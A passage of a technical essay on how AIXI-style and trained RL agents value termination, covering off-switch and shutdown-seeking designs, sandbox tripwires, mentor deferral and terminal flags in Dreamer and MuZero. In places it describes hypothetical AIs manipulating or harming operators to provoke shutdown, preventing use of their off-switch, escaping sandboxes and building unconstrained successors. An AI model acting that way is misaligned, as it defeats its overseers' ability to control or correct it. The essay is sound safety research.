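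One step in the proof does support their summary. If we instead weight the squared differences by μ_norm, under which no history ends, the total is still at most K(μ_norm) · ln 2, where K(μ_norm) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ_norm. AIXI's estimated risk therefore goes to zero on almost every history that μ_norm could produce. If the risk is constant, agents that have survived t steps have seen percepts with exactly the probabilities that μ_norm gives. So the bound under μ_norm does describe what long-lived survivors come to believe, although none of them survives for ever.

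It also limits the total risk such an agent can ever expect. In the example with equal beliefs, the agent initially gives itself a chance of 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.9ᵗ of surviving t steps, which is always above one half. Its estimated risks, added up over all time, therefore stay below ln 2, or about 0.69, while the true risks add up to 1 every ten steps. For AIXI, the corresponding limit is again K(μ_norm) · ln 2, averaged over the histories of μ_norm. With a shortest description of 100 bits, this is about 69, enough for an estimate of 10 percent to persist for several hundred steps. The estimate also need not decline smoothly, since it can rise again at moments that a short program can single out.

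AIXI could also consider the next step nearly riskless and still doubt that it will last forever. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a result that, under Solomonoff's prior, confidence in a claim such as "all future rewards will be non-negative" can grow more slowly than any computable function, though confidence about the near future typically comes much sooner. The same is presumably true of the claim that the history will never end.

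### The cliff that nobody jumps off

All of this concerns the actions that AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal", because it may not learn whether an action it never takes would be fatal. In their example, the agent can at every step either stay where it is, which is always safe and brings the same percept, or jump off a cliff, which is certain to end the history. An agent that always stays faces no risk, so every factor in the formula for the odds is 1, and its belief that the cliff is fatal stays at its initial strength.

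AIμ with positive rewards will never jump off the cliff. The paper's claim that AIXI will never jump either is not always true, because AIXI's choice depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose that staying gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and that jumping would give 1 at every step if the cliff were harmless. Under the recursive value, AIXI jumps once it gives more than half the weight to the hypothesis that the cliff is harmless.

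Beliefs can thus settle in two opposite ways, and the perilous environment shows where they divide. This time the agent doesn't know whether action 2, which gives twice the reward of the safe action 1, carries a one-half risk of ending or none. If q is the agent's belief in the risk, always choosing action 2 has a recursive value of

q · 2/3 + (1 − q) · 2

which is greater than 1, the value of always choosing action 1, when q is below 3/4. An agent that starts at q = 0.8 plays safe, learns nothing about action 2, and is still at 0.8 after a million steps. An agent that starts at 0.7 takes action 2, and every step it survives makes it more willing to take the next. If the risk is real, one such agent in 32 is still running after five steps, and by then its belief in the risk has dropped to about 7 percent. A small difference at the start has become the difference between permanent caution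 and growing recklessness, and in neither case does experience correct a mistaken belief.

### Priors that forbid the test

An agent can be just as stubborn about a danger that doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a suitable prior can hold AIXI to almost any behaviour in this way. Choose a computable policy π and a small number ε. Then define an environment ν that copies the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from it. The new mixture is

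ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight between them, and the threat, ν, keeps its weight of 1/(1 + ε) indefinitely. With rewards between 0 and 1, departing from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so the agent follows π as long as π's expected value is more than ε. If ε = 0.01, the threat has 99 percent of the weight and can keep the agent on any policy worth more than 0.01. In a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

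Leike and Hutter call this prior "dogmatic" and regard the universal machine behind it as unnatural, but it is hard to find a criterion that excludes this machine. One could require the new machine to run the old one's programs with little extra length, but it would meet that requirement, since the extra length is only 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

The threat in their proof is a stream of zero rewards, not missing mass. Under the recursive value, ν could stop producing percepts instead and nothing would change, because stopping and receiving zero rewards forever are both worth 0. But a normalized agent would ignore a ν that stops, and judge any departure from π by ξ alone.

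*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, includes an environment that can illustrate this. An agent searches a grid for a square that dispenses reward. Some squares can be traps, which hold the agent permanently and give it the lowest reward at every step, and the agent can tell a trap from an empty square only by stepping on it. If the grid had no traps but a dogmatic prior made the agent almost certain that every neighbouring square was one, the agent would stay where it was and never find out that it was wrong.

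### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that the obvious remedy, making the agent explore, guarantees disaster if the agent explores enough to guarantee success. They study strongly asymptotically optimal agents. In every computable environment, such an agent's value approaches, with probability one, the best value attainable from wherever it has ended up. Such agents exist, at least for limited planning horizons. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs one, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

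The cliff illustrates the argument. A second environment could match the first except that the first jump leads to a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The two environments produce the same percepts until the agent jumps, so an agent that never jumps in the first would never jump in the second either, and there it would fall short of the best value for ever. The guarantee covers the second environment, so the agent has to jump in both.

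The general proof repeats this for any computable course of action and any number of trials, since the reward might always begin after one more attempt. It assumes that the true environment doesn't already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent with nothing left to gain could stop exploring. The agent then tries every course of action infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of them has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With probability one, the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for agents that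 approach the best value only on average over time.

Their environments have no missing mass, and they deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any event. Destruction could be an explicit death percept with zero reward, so the result also applies to environments that end. A disaster doesn't break the optimality guarantee, because once an agent is in a trap, no policy does any better, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

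AIXI gives no such guarantee and may stop exploring even where exploration is harmless. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the step will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what the alternative leads to. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

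The proposed agent, Mentee, hands control to a mentor whenever it expects to learn enough from watching, so its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and defers to it less and less often. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs, so it can still jump off a cliff it believes is harmless, even if the mentor stays away from the cliff.

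## Choosing the value of an ended history on purpose

A designer can also give an agent a particular attitude to termination by choosing the default reward. Martin and colleagues proposed making termination the best outcome for an agent, so that an agent capable enough to end itself does so. Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the opposite. Their agent assumes very large losses are possible, so it avoids anything unfamiliar and hands over control when it expects to do badly.

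### A tripwire made of negative rewards

Under the recursive value, an agent with only negative rewards prefers an ending to anything else. Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerous. Most tripwires require a designer to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system may find a way around that condition. The negative-reward agent doesn't need one because, in their view, once it is competent enough to destroy itself, it will do so instead of improving itself toward superintelligence. Until then it can do useful work, provided that good work brings its rewards closer to zero.

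The tripwire acts when the agent values ending itself above continuing to work. Suppose the agent gets a reward of −0.2 for each step it works and −1 for each step it doesn't, and that it must stop working for n steps to end itself. Working forever is then worth −0.2, and ending itself is worth −(1 − γⁿ). With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers to end itself if this takes at most 22 steps. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 223 steps. These thresholds depend on the agent's patience and the reward for working, not directly on how dangerous the agent is. An agent with an easy way to end itself would therefore be useless, and a dangerous agent could keep running if it had no way to end itself.

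Martin and colleagues concede that a death-seeking agent is itself a safety risk, and that it is hard to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. In the example, the patient agent may spend 223 steps doing whatever brings its termination closer, and its rewards don't distinguish harmless methods from destructive ones.

If missing probability mass does not represent death, an AIXI might expect a switched-off computer to give it negative rewards forever, rather than no percepts. It would then have no reason to seek shutdown. A designer could add an explicit death state with a reward of 0, but would then have to specify what counts as death, and the proposal was meant to avoid specifying such conditions.

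### Agents whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea without relying on missing mass. They would give an AI the single final goal of being shut down and put it in an "unfriendly environment", where it can't reach that goal until it has done its work or acquired a dangerous ability. If the designers fear hacking, they could lock the off-button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If they fear it will get onto the internet, they could put the shutdown procedure on a website.

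Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. For example, it could mean that the AI's use of computing power falls below some threshold. Shutdown also ends the AI's precautions, because an AI that has shut down can't check anything. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making more. Before shutting down, an AI could still take extreme precautions, such as disempowering anyone who might interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might resist this, so just attempting to shut down would be more reliable.

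Training could still produce the wrong goal. An AI rewarded for pressing an off-button might come to value pressing it, and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson mention Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible way to build in the intended goal more deeply. They also worry that an AI that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none is left.

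### Provoking people into pressing the button

The best-known objection comes from Nate Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. If its task is hard, it may be easier to frighten or anger its operators than to finish the work. The risk of being switched off would normally deter an AI from threatening harm to get money, but an AI that wants to be switched off gets what it wants whether people give in or fight back. It may even have a reason to cause real damage, if that works faster than a threat.

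Goldstein and Robinson treat this as an environment design problem. Suppose an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself turned off. Its designers can shut it down and change the next version so that misbehaving no longer benefits it. One method is a slow shutdown, which keeps the AI running for a while with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. In the earlier example, 50 steps at a reward of −1 before the end would make misbehaving worth −0.39, so an agent with γ = 0.99 would prefer working, which is worth −0.2. For an agent with γ = 0.999, the delay would have to be longer than 223 steps.

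This reply works if the first failure is mild and the AI expects its operators to impose the delay. It is much weaker if the quickest way to provoke a shutdown is to cause a disaster, because the damage would happen before anyone could improve the design.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks that shutdown-seeking agents are unlikely to be very useful, though he cites Martin et al. and Goldstein and Robinson for the opposite view. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs to test their methods and then deploy AIs with other goals, but they acknowledge that the deployed AIs would have no tripwire.

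### What a proof of safety would need

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, places the AI inside two nested sandboxes (enclosures that limit what a program can reach). The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast off-button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. The AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly without affecting much else, and if it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful. Conitzer suggests making the primary goal "press the button and thereby shut down", because an AI whose goal is only to press the button might find a way to stay on afterwards, and one whose goal is only to be off might choose a destructive method.

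He then lists assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous AI:

- For every dangerous set of capabilities, some strictly lower set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The proof is that before anyone could build a dangerous AI, a weaker one would have shut itself down, and development would have stopped. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and doesn't claim that they hold. The first assumption also removes the main advantage that Martin and colleagues saw in their tripwire, because designers again have to anticipate every dangerous ability. If they fear manipulation, for instance, they could require the AI to solve puzzles about other minds before it can shut itself down, but the puzzles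 would have to be easier than manipulating a person.

The last assumption is about people. After a shutdown, developers might restart the AI in a stronger inner sandbox, and repeat this until it breaks out of the outer one. Or the AI might work well for years, until society depends on it, and then find the exit. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI finds either at once or never. He also thinks an AI might waste effort looking for the exit, though a well-designed AI should soon give up and do its work. An AI trained to complete every objective might instead postpone its shutdown until it has finished the secondary objective, possibly making major changes in the world to do so.

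### Aiming for neither attitude

A designer might prefer an agent that neither seeks nor resists shutdown, but a default reward can rarely achieve this. As Thornley explains, if an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to either life breaks the tie. In the perilous environment, for example, the Choquet agent is indifferent only when the default reward is exactly 1/2.

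Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. Under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any step. The result resembles Solomonoff normalization and has a similar drawback. In the perilous environment, this agent would take the dangerous action, because that action gives more reward in a life of any given length.

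Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that neutrality is the right aim. He drops the usual requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He also objects that a neutral agent performs worse than it could whenever running for longer would do more good.

### Golden handcuffs

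In Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs design, the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. Rescaling the true rewards into the top of the range that the agent considers possible has the same effect. With L = 99, they would lie between 0.99 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the agent has learned to expect such rewards, it can gain very little from a novel scheme and might lose a great deal.

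One or more trusted mentors, who may be people or programs, can act in the agent's place. At each step t, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the highest value that any policy could achieve according to its mixture. If this is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.
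3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

The random turns provide exploration, so the agent can learn what the mentors know without trying unfamiliar things itself. The turns slowly become rarer. With γ = 0.99, a turn at step one million lasts about 230 steps, and mentors act roughly 70 percent of the time. By step one trillion, their share has fallen to about 4 percent.

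The capability result is about regret, which is how far the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's. Ebtekar and Cohen show that, for any fixed ε above 0, the expected number of the first T steps with regret of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). The share of such steps therefore goes to zero for small ε. The bound does not cover mentors that the agent almost never picks. It assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, never stops producing percepts and never gives a negative reward.

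Regret compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's present situation. If the agent has already caused a disaster, the mentor also starts from its aftermath, so low regret doesn't imply safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove safety separately, using a measure of how novel a situation is.

### Novelty and the instruction to stop

The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts exactly at its end. Low stopping complexity is a sign of novelty. For example, "stop the first time the reactor door opens" is a short program, even if the history before that moment is long and complicated. Most moments in a familiar routine have no such short description, so a program needs to be longer to stop at one of them.

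It is an imperfect sign because "stop at step 1,000,000" is also a short program. Wyeth's first objection to interpreting missing probability mass as death applies here too.

The stopping probability of a history is the chance that a random program halts exactly at the end of that history. Since a program can halt only once, these probabilities add up to less than one along any history. Fewer than 1,000 moments in a history can therefore have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more, and in general the stopping probability can't stay at or above a fixed positive level forever.

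The safety proof turns each stopping program into a threat. For every such program, the agent's prior includes a hypothesis that predicts normal percepts until the program halts, and a reward of −L forever after. This hypothesis is only a fixed number of bits longer than the programs it combines. At a moment with a high stopping probability, the agent therefore gives substantial weight to permanent disaster. If that weight is p, the agent's value is at most

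1 − (L + 1)p

because every other outcome is worth at most 1. The bound reaches −1 when p is 2/(L + 1), or 2 percent for L = 99, and a mentor then takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if a program of K bits can recognize an event, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for a fixed constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never causes the event before a mentor has done so. If L is a hundred times larger, it can't cause the event before the tenth occurrence. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are dangerous, but L has to be large, and one term in the regret bound grows with the cube of L. Even ignoring C, an event that takes 30 bits to recognize requires an L above one billion.

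The agent also avoids new things that would be good. If no mentor can perform a task at a superhuman level, the agent may not be able to either. The mentors have to be safe even in situations the agent creates. The agent might also build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What the handcuffs do with missing mass

In the main version of Golden Handcuffs, the reward of −L comes from hypotheses that predict it, not from missing mass. The hypotheses may still have missing mass, although the true environment has none. When a hypothesis stops producing percepts, Ebtekar and Cohen set the missing rewards to 0 "for simplicity". They expect their results to hold with normalization too, or with any default between −L and 1. The safety proof supports this for fixed defaults, since it requires only that outcomes other than permanent disaster be worth at most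 1.

They also describe a version in which no hypothesis predicts a negative reward, but missing rewards count as −L. A hypothesis can then imply a loss for the agent just by stopping. This is an instance of the Choquet integral, with −L as the lowest possible reward.

This last version deters risk in the perilous environment. With a default reward of m, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2(1 + m)/3, which becomes 2(1 − L)/3 for m = −L, while the safe policy is still worth 1. More generally, if the dangerous action ends the history with probability q, the agent takes it only when q is below 1/(3 + 2L).

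| L | Value of the dangerous policy when q = 1/2 | Highest risk per step that the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | −6 | 4.3% |
| 100 | −66 | 0.49% |
| 1,000 | −666 | 0.05% |

The rewards of 1 and 2 are outside the range that Golden Handcuffs uses, but halving every number, including L, would bring them into it without changing any choice.

Ebtekar and Cohen expect the same theorems to hold under normalization, a default of 0 and a default of −L, so the theorems don't settle which treatment to use, even though the dangerous policy has very different values under each. If the agent expects its off-switch to end its percepts, a default of −L also gives it a very strong reason to prevent anyone from using the switch. That reason is weaker or absent under the other treatments. The safety result limits such interference only where a short program can recognize it and no mentor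 has interfered in the same way.

### Deferring to a mentor with an approximate predictor

A real agent would have to decide when to defer using a learned approximation of the ideal mixture. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies how far that decision can be trusted. Let b be a bound on how much the ideal and learned predictors can differ in the probability of any event, under any policy that the agent considers. With returns between −L and 1, the two predictors' values for the same policy then differ by at most (L + 1)b. If the agent's planning adds an error of at most ζ, both predictors lead to the same decision whenever the ideal value is further from the threshold than

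(L + 1)b + ζ

An agent that raises its threshold by (L + 1)b always defers when the ideal agent would. With L = 99 and b = 0.001, the threshold rises from −1 to −0.9. With b = 0.02, it rises to 1, the highest possible value, and the agent always defers. Suwandi's bound guarantees that b is below 0.02 only if the learned predictor's average loss per episode is within about 0.001 bits of the ideal predictor's. This allowance shrinks with the square of L + 1, so an approximate agent is much harder to trust at the large values of L that the safety result needs.

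Rare situations are harder still. If a history has probability p in training, the prediction error after it can be 1/p times the average error for a whole episode. Suwandi shows that this factor is unavoidable. In his example, two predictors agree until a percept that occurs with probability p. After that percept, one predictor assigns probability 1 to an outcome and the other assigns it 1/2. As p shrinks, the average error goes to zero, but the error in value after the percept can remain 1/2. For histories that never occur in training, there is no guarantee. This is a serious problem for Golden Handcuffs because its mentors are supposed to take over in novel situations.

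Two agents that always agree about when to defer may still not be equally safe. Suppose there are two equally likely environments. In one, action 0 gives a reward of 1 and action 1 gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent breaks the tie by a fixed rule and takes action 0. An agent whose learned predictor slightly overrates action 1 takes action 1 instead. Both expect a reward of about 1/2, so with a threshold of 0 neither defers. In the first environment, the ideal agent never fails and the learned one always does, however small the prediction error. The roles reverse in the second environment, so the learned agent is no worse on average, but it may fail in an environment where the ideal agent is safe. Suwandi notes that this doesn't contradict the Golden Handcuffs theorem, which has its own assumptions.

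All these results assume a finite horizon and probabilities that add up to one. Suwandi states that an extension to AIXI must specify how it treats termination or missing mass, along with its rewards and discounting. Adding an explicit termination percept is one option, but it changes the environment, so one would have to recheck the proofs' assumptions. His universal mixture avoids the choice by including only environments that keep producing percepts with probability one.

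## How trained agents represent the end of an episode

Practical agents predict with neural networks or other models fitted to data, rather than with a mixture of all programs. The probabilities in these fitted models add up to one by construction. A typical network gives every possible outcome a positive score and divides each score by the total. No probability can go missing, so an ending affects the agent's choices only if a designer has represented it explicitly.

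### When endings leave no record

The example with percepts A and B shows what a model learns when it has no outcome for the end of a history. Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the first percept from the 1,000 histories drawn from that mixture. The 250 that stop at once contain no percepts, so the network learns probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Solomonoff normalization gives the same result, although the engineer did not choose to normalize. If the engineer adds "the history has ended" as a third outcome, the network learns probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.25 for the end.

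MC-AIXI, the best-known working approximation of AIXI, has no missing mass either. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the mixture over all programs with a mixture over prediction trees, which predict each bit of the next percept from the latest bits of the history. For each context, the agent counts the bits that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a one is

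(b + ½)/(a + b + 1)

and a zero gets the rest. After three zeros and a single one, for example, a one has probability 0.3 and a zero 0.7. After a thousand ones in a row, a zero still has a probability of about 0.0005, but the absence of any further bit has none. The weights of the trees also add up to exactly one, so the mixture has no gap either.

MC-AIXI encodes rewards as non-negative integers, so in tasks with penalties Veness and colleagues add a constant to every reward, "without loss of generality". That is correct for MC-AIXI because it plans a fixed number of steps ahead with a model in which all of those steps occur, so the constant raises the value of every plan equally. For AIXI with the recursive value, the same constant could turn an agent that seeks termination into one that avoids it.

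In MC-AIXI's version of Pac-Man, the agent loses 50 points when a ghost catches it, and the game then restarts with new food in the maze. The agent's history continues through the restart, so the time after a capture has the value of a new game. This differs from both the zero that the recursive value assigns after termination and the value of continuing the old game.

Some recent theory also excludes missing mass by assumption. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent that predicts its future reward directly instead of modelling its environment. The paper covers only environments in which the probabilities of all histories of a given length add up to one.

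### A flag that cuts off the future

Many trained agents learn a value for each state, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. Unlike the values in the theory of AIXI, these are usually not divided by the total discount, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ). The agent learns by bootstrapping, which means that it uses its own estimate for the next state in place of the rewards still to come. After a step with reward r, it moves its estimate for the previous state toward the target

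r + γ(1 − d) · V(next state)

The terminal flag d is 1 if the episode has truly ended and 0 otherwise. Suppose a walking robot gets a reward of 1 per step and γ is 0.99. If it never falls, its value is 100. If it falls and the episode ends, the flag removes the second term, so the target for that step is 1.

The flag therefore assigns a reward of 0 to the time after an ending, as the recursive value does, so adding a constant to every reward can again change the agent's choices. Unlike Martin and colleagues' definition of death, the target includes the reward r for the fatal step. In the perilous environment, including or excluding that reward is enough to change whether the agent takes the dangerous action. A programmer settles this, perhaps without noticing, by choosing what reward to record on a fatal step.

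If the programmer forgets the flag, the target at a true ending is r + γV(next state), which includes estimated future reward even though the agent will never act from that state. No later reward corrects the estimate there, so the network extrapolates from similar states in which the episode continued. In the perilous environment, where every step looks the same, the dangerous policy's estimated value is 2 (after dividing by the total discount) if fatal steps still give their reward. This is the same value as under Solomonoff normalization.

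Forgetting the flag does not match normalization exactly, because the fatal step's own reward still counts. If fatal steps give a reward of 0, the dangerous policy is worth 1 without the flag, the same as the safe one, but 2 under normalization. An explicit penalty for falling or crashing would still deter the agent, because forgetting the flag removes only the loss of later rewards.

### Time limits that aren't endings

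Episodes also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) discusses simulated robots that learn to run, such as HalfCheetah, which runs until a time limit (1,000 steps by default) and could have kept going. Others, such as Hopper and Humanoid, have the same kind of limit but can also reach a natural ending. Only a natural ending should set the flag. At a time limit, the agent should keep the term γV(next state), as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends. According to *Learning to Locomote*, programmers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

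Setting the flag at a time limit invents a death. Imagine a robot that runs steadily, so that every step looks the same and pays 1, and suppose that it can't see a clock. One step in every 1,000 carries a false flag, so the learned value satisfies

V = 1 + γ · 0.999 · V

The robot's value V is 91 instead of 100 with γ = 0.99, and 500 instead of 1,000 with γ = 0.999. These are the values of an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at every step. If the reward were −1 per step instead of 1, this false chance of dying would raise the value at γ = 0.999 from −1,000 to −500.

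A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes. The termination flag is then correct, but the agent needs to see the time. Otherwise it has to give the same value to situations that look alike but differ in how much reward is left.

Programs often restart an environment automatically when an episode stops, which can cause another error. If the "next state" in the target comes from after the restart, the agent bootstraps from the beginning of a new episode. It then values a time limit, or a death not flagged as terminal, as a transition to a new episode, just as MC-AIXI values a capture in Pac-Man.

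### A learned chance of continuing

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, and then practise on futures that the model generates. No real environment signals the end of an episode in these futures, so the model has to predict when episodes end.

The Dreamer agents do this. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced DreamerV2, whose world model predicts the discount for each step. The training target is 0.999 within an episode and 0 at its end. In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, the discount is fixed at 0.997 and the model predicts only whether the episode continues. If c is the predicted continuation probability, the simplest form of the target is

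r + γ · c · V(next state)

The full version combines V with rewards from later in the imagined future, which is about 15 steps long, with another factor of c for each further step. Since c depends on the imagined state, which depends on the preceding action, the agent can learn that some actions are more dangerous than others.

Such a model is equivalent to a semimeasure. Let p(s′ | s,a) be the model's probability for the next state s′ after action a in state s. These probabilities add up to one. If we multiply them by c,

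ν(s′ | s,a) = c · p(s′ | s,a)

they add up to c, so the missing mass is 1 − c. (If c varies with s′, the missing mass is 1 minus its average.) With p = 2/3 for A, p = 1/3 for B and c = 0.75, we get back the 0.5, 0.25 and missing 0.25 of the running example. Solomonoff normalization would set c to 1 and keep only p. Dreamer learns both factors, with separate parts of the network.

Apart from the reward on the last step, the target is then the recursive value for ν, so an ending is worth zero reward and adding a constant to every reward can change what the agent prefers. DreamerV3 divides its returns (the discounted totals of reward) by their typical range. Hafner and colleagues note that subtracting an offset from the returns would not change how the agent learns to act. That holds when the same number is subtracted from every return, but subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the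 return more when the agent survives longer.

In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earns 1 point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, once per episode. It also earns 0.01 points for each heart of health it gains and loses 0.01 for each heart it loses. An episode lasts until the player dies or 36,000 steps have passed, so an agent that dies early misses the points for the items it hasn't yet collected. Once it has the diamond, there is almost no reward left to earn, so a perfectly trained agent would be nearly indifferent to dying.

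The predicted probability that the episode continues also affects how much the agent learns from each imagined step. DreamerV2 weights each step by the product of the predicted discounts before it, which is the discounted probability that the episode is still running. If the model predicts a 50% chance that the episode ends at some step, all later steps count half as much in training.

### How a model can see its own endings

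Unlike AIXI, a Dreamer agent can observe endings, because it trains on past episodes, including ones that ended. It can therefore learn a constant risk of ending that AIXI would gradually stop believing in.

How the program samples from that store affects the model's estimate of the chance that an episode will end. DreamerV2 trains on sequences of 50 steps. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 such sequences, and only one of them includes the last step. If all were equally likely to be sampled, the last step would make up 1 in 47,550 of the steps used in training, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the steps in the episode. Where an ending comes without warning, the model would then underestimate its chance by a factor of almost 50.

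Hafner and colleagues avoid undersampling the end of an episode by picking the starting step uniformly from the whole episode and moving it back to the start of the final 50-step sequence if fewer than 50 steps remain. In a 1,000-step episode, that sequence is drawn 5 percent of the time, so the last step makes up 1 in 1,000 training steps, which is its true share. Without this adjustment, sampling would have given the agent much the same false confidence in survival that AIXI gets from Bayes' rule.

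### A false one percent

A small error in the continuation probability c can have a large effect because it compounds at every step. If c is constant, a reward n steps away has weight (γc)ⁿ, and a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γc). This value, called the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent plans. With c = 1, DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 1/0.003, or about 333 steps.

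If episodes never end but the model predicts a 1 percent chance of an ending at every step, γc is 0.997 × 0.99 = 0.98703, and the effective horizon falls to 1/0.01297, or about 77 steps. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times per second, the horizon drops from about 17 seconds to about 4.

This error makes the agent undervalue distant rewards. A reward 333 steps away has a weight of 0.013 instead of 0.37. The agent would therefore value a reward of 10 after 333 steps at 0.13 instead of 3.7, and would prefer a reward of 1 now.

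The table gives the effective horizon for three discounts. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* uses 0.99 for simulated robots, DreamerV3 uses 0.997 and DreamerV2 uses 0.999.

| False chance of an ending per step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 250 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 77 | 91 |
| 5% | 17 | 19 | 20 |

More patient agents lose more of their horizon. At a false risk of 5 percent, all three agents have nearly the same horizon, so the designer's choice of discount hardly matters. But flagging Minecraft's 36,000-step limit as a death would do little harm, because it would shorten DreamerV3's horizon only from 333 steps to about 330.

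Training penalizes such an error only weakly. Predicting a 99 percent chance of continuing, when the episode always continues, adds only about 0.01 nats per step to the loss (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). For comparison, DreamerV3 is designed to ignore errors in its predictions of the next internal state once they are below 1 nat. Training would still correct an error that applied everywhere, but one confined to rare situations could last much longer.

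An error confined to one situation affects choices differently. If the model wrongly predicts a 1 percent chance of an ending after one particular action, the agent's estimate of future value shrinks toward zero by about 1 percent each time it takes that action. This makes the agent avoid the action needlessly when rewards are positive and favor it when they are negative. If the model instead misses a real risk of ending, the effect is similar to forgetting the termination flag.

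### Searching past the end of a game

MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari video games, has no continuation probability. It plans by searching through sequences of moves with a learned model. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched with a simulator that had the rules of the game, and stopped searching where the game ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero's search gives terminal states no special treatment and can continue past them. The training treats terminal states as absorbing, so the network should keep predicting the same value however far the search goes beyond the end.

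That value depends on the game. In an Atari game, an absorbing state with no further reward is worth 0, which agrees with the terminal flag. In a board game, MuZero predicts the final result, so a finished game should keep the value of its result, such as 1 for a win. Winning sooner is no better than winning later because the discount is 1.

In the theory, an absorbing state lasts for ever, but a network has to learn this from examples, and MuZero trains on only five imagined steps at a time. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) tested how well it learns this in Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins. In one search, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. The researchers also continued the model for 100 steps past the end of 500 games and found that its values matched the real results for about 10 steps.

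That seems to be enough for ordinary play. States past the end make up a larger share of the search in the last few moves of a game, and in larger searches. A search of 400 simulations has an average depth of about 15 moves, so one that begins near the end of a game could go beyond the reliable range. The program still played well, which *Demystifying MuZero Planning* attributes partly to the search averaging many values, since individual errors tend to cancel. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero has no separate number that an engineer could inspect to see whether the model predicts an ending.

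### World models in 2026

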